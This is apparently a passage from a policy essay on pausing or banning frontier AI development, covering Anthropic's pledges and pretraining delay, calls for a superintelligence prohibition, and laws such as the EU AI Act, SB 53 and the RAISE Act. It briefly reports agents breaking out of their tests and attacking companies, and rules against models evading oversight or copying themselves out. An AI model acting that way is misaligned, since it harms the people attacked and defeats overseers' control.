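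Kaplan is right that one company's pause may prevent little if others are about to build the same thing. But Anthropic's old pledge was most valuable if keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped it before having to find out whether it would. If every company promises to stop only when the others do, none of them will stop, even if they all keep their promises. They would need to agree on a limit and have a way to see who has crossed it, which Pachocki's proposal begins to address.

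By the summer, many employees wanted such coordination. In July, 1,324 people at frontier AI companies, including Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Willison, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company said the call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not to current ones.

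Anthropic's prospectus says the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but expects the whole industry to take part in any other slowdown. On his reading, the company's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A pledge not to build dangerous models would conflict with the plan.

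Anthropic then put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to Amodei's essay of 30 November, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It did so mainly to improve security around the weights and the model's alignment. Johnson had described a six-week delay to a public release, but this delay comes before pretraining, so the model doesn't exist while it lasts. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

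Outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism and adds that the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes the delay happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that the company was making other sacrifices too, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit could in principle confirm the dates and the staff moves.

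### Calls for a ban

Some people want governments to stop companies from building certain models. In March 2023 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this far too weak. He argued that building something smarter than people would kill everyone. He wanted an international treaty banning it, which governments would enforce by bombing illegal data centres if necessary.

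In *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Silk objected that such warnings were too vague for the public to judge. He asked how a chatbot would become a threat to humanity and how an AI would escape from the computers it ran on. He thought that biased algorithms, predictive policing and the power of a few companies deserved more attention. He also noted that people who feared for jobs had called for pauses in scientific research in the 1920s and 1930s, and that no pause had followed. Part of his objection is weaker now, because agents broke out of their tests and attacked real companies in 2026, but none of those attacks came close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

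In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, published a shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible.

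The prohibition would end only when its conditions were met, which is an advantage over the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, which would end whether or not anyone had solved anything. But a developer can't tell from the definition whether its next training run would break the rule, because nobody knows what test score or model size would indicate superintelligence. Scientific consensus on safety is also hard to reach, because scientists may not agree that a system is safe until they have studied one, and the prohibition would prevent them from doing so. Supporters can answer that engineers often have to show that a design is safe before they may build it, and that being unable to show this is a reason not to start.

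*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as arguing that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, and that good choices can make the risks very small. thezvi doubts that careful operations are enough for systems much more capable than today's. If that doubt is correct, a ban on building such systems would be very valuable even if it meant losing large benefits, whereas on Amodei's view it would mostly remove from the field the developers who obey it.

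### Laws against making and laws against using

A few laws forbid people to make something, but most rules on AI apply when someone sells or uses it.

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Effect on a model that nobody releases |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans developing, producing or keeping biological weapons | None directly, since it covers weapons and not AI models |
| British Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying tools made to create child abuse images | Applies even if the maker keeps the tool private |
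| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Bans selling, putting into service or using certain AI systems | Applies once the developer puts the system to use, but not to earlier research |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require a published plan for managing catastrophic risk | Cover internal use, but don't ban any model |
| US deletion orders | Make a company destroy models built from wrongly obtained data | Apply after the company has built the model |

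The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, is the clearest precedent for forbidding people to make something dangerous. It allows a laboratory to keep a dangerous microbe for a peaceful purpose, such as developing a vaccine, in quantities which that purpose justifies. A ban that depends on purpose is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. The treaty also has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

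The British bill takes the same approach. Its offence covers tools made or adapted to produce images of child abuse and carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. Someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image generator for that purpose commits the offence even without sharing the result, but the company that made the generator doesn't. Checking in advance whether a general model could produce such images was still a problem, because testers risked breaking the law themselves. In November 2025 the government proposed to let approved organisations carry out these tests.

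Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited certain practices, including the use of systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview did. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A European laboratory could therefore develop such a system and withhold it from release.

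The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It doesn't clearly specify whether this requirement covers internal use, though Delaney and colleagues think it arguably does. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice must tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. They must also guard against a model copying itself out of the company.

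California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose text is substantially identical, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Under both, a large developer must describe how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight, and review its safeguards before using the model extensively. It must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

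Neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer must follow the plan it writes, however strict, but can comply by writing a weak one. California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and a means of shutting a model down before they started training it. It would also have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not training one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing among other things that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

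American regulators have occasionally ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures after misleading them about how it used face recognition. That order came closer to reversing a decision to build than the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, which interrupted access to two models but left the weights in place. But the commission acted because of how Everalbum treated its users' data, not because the models were too capable.

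Congress could go further. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in autumn 2026 would have let the executive branch block the development or deployment of a model, though Calvin complained that it set an enormously high bar for doing so. In his November essay, Amodei also asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

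A law against building some general-purpose models would need a line that developers can recognise in advance and inspectors can check. Existing laws mostly base this line on the computing power used in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Large training runs need enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a germ laboratory. But as developers find more efficient methods, they can build a more capable model with the same number of operations. For this reason, according to thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus preferred perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But measuring perplexity requires access to the model, whereas an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without the developer's help.
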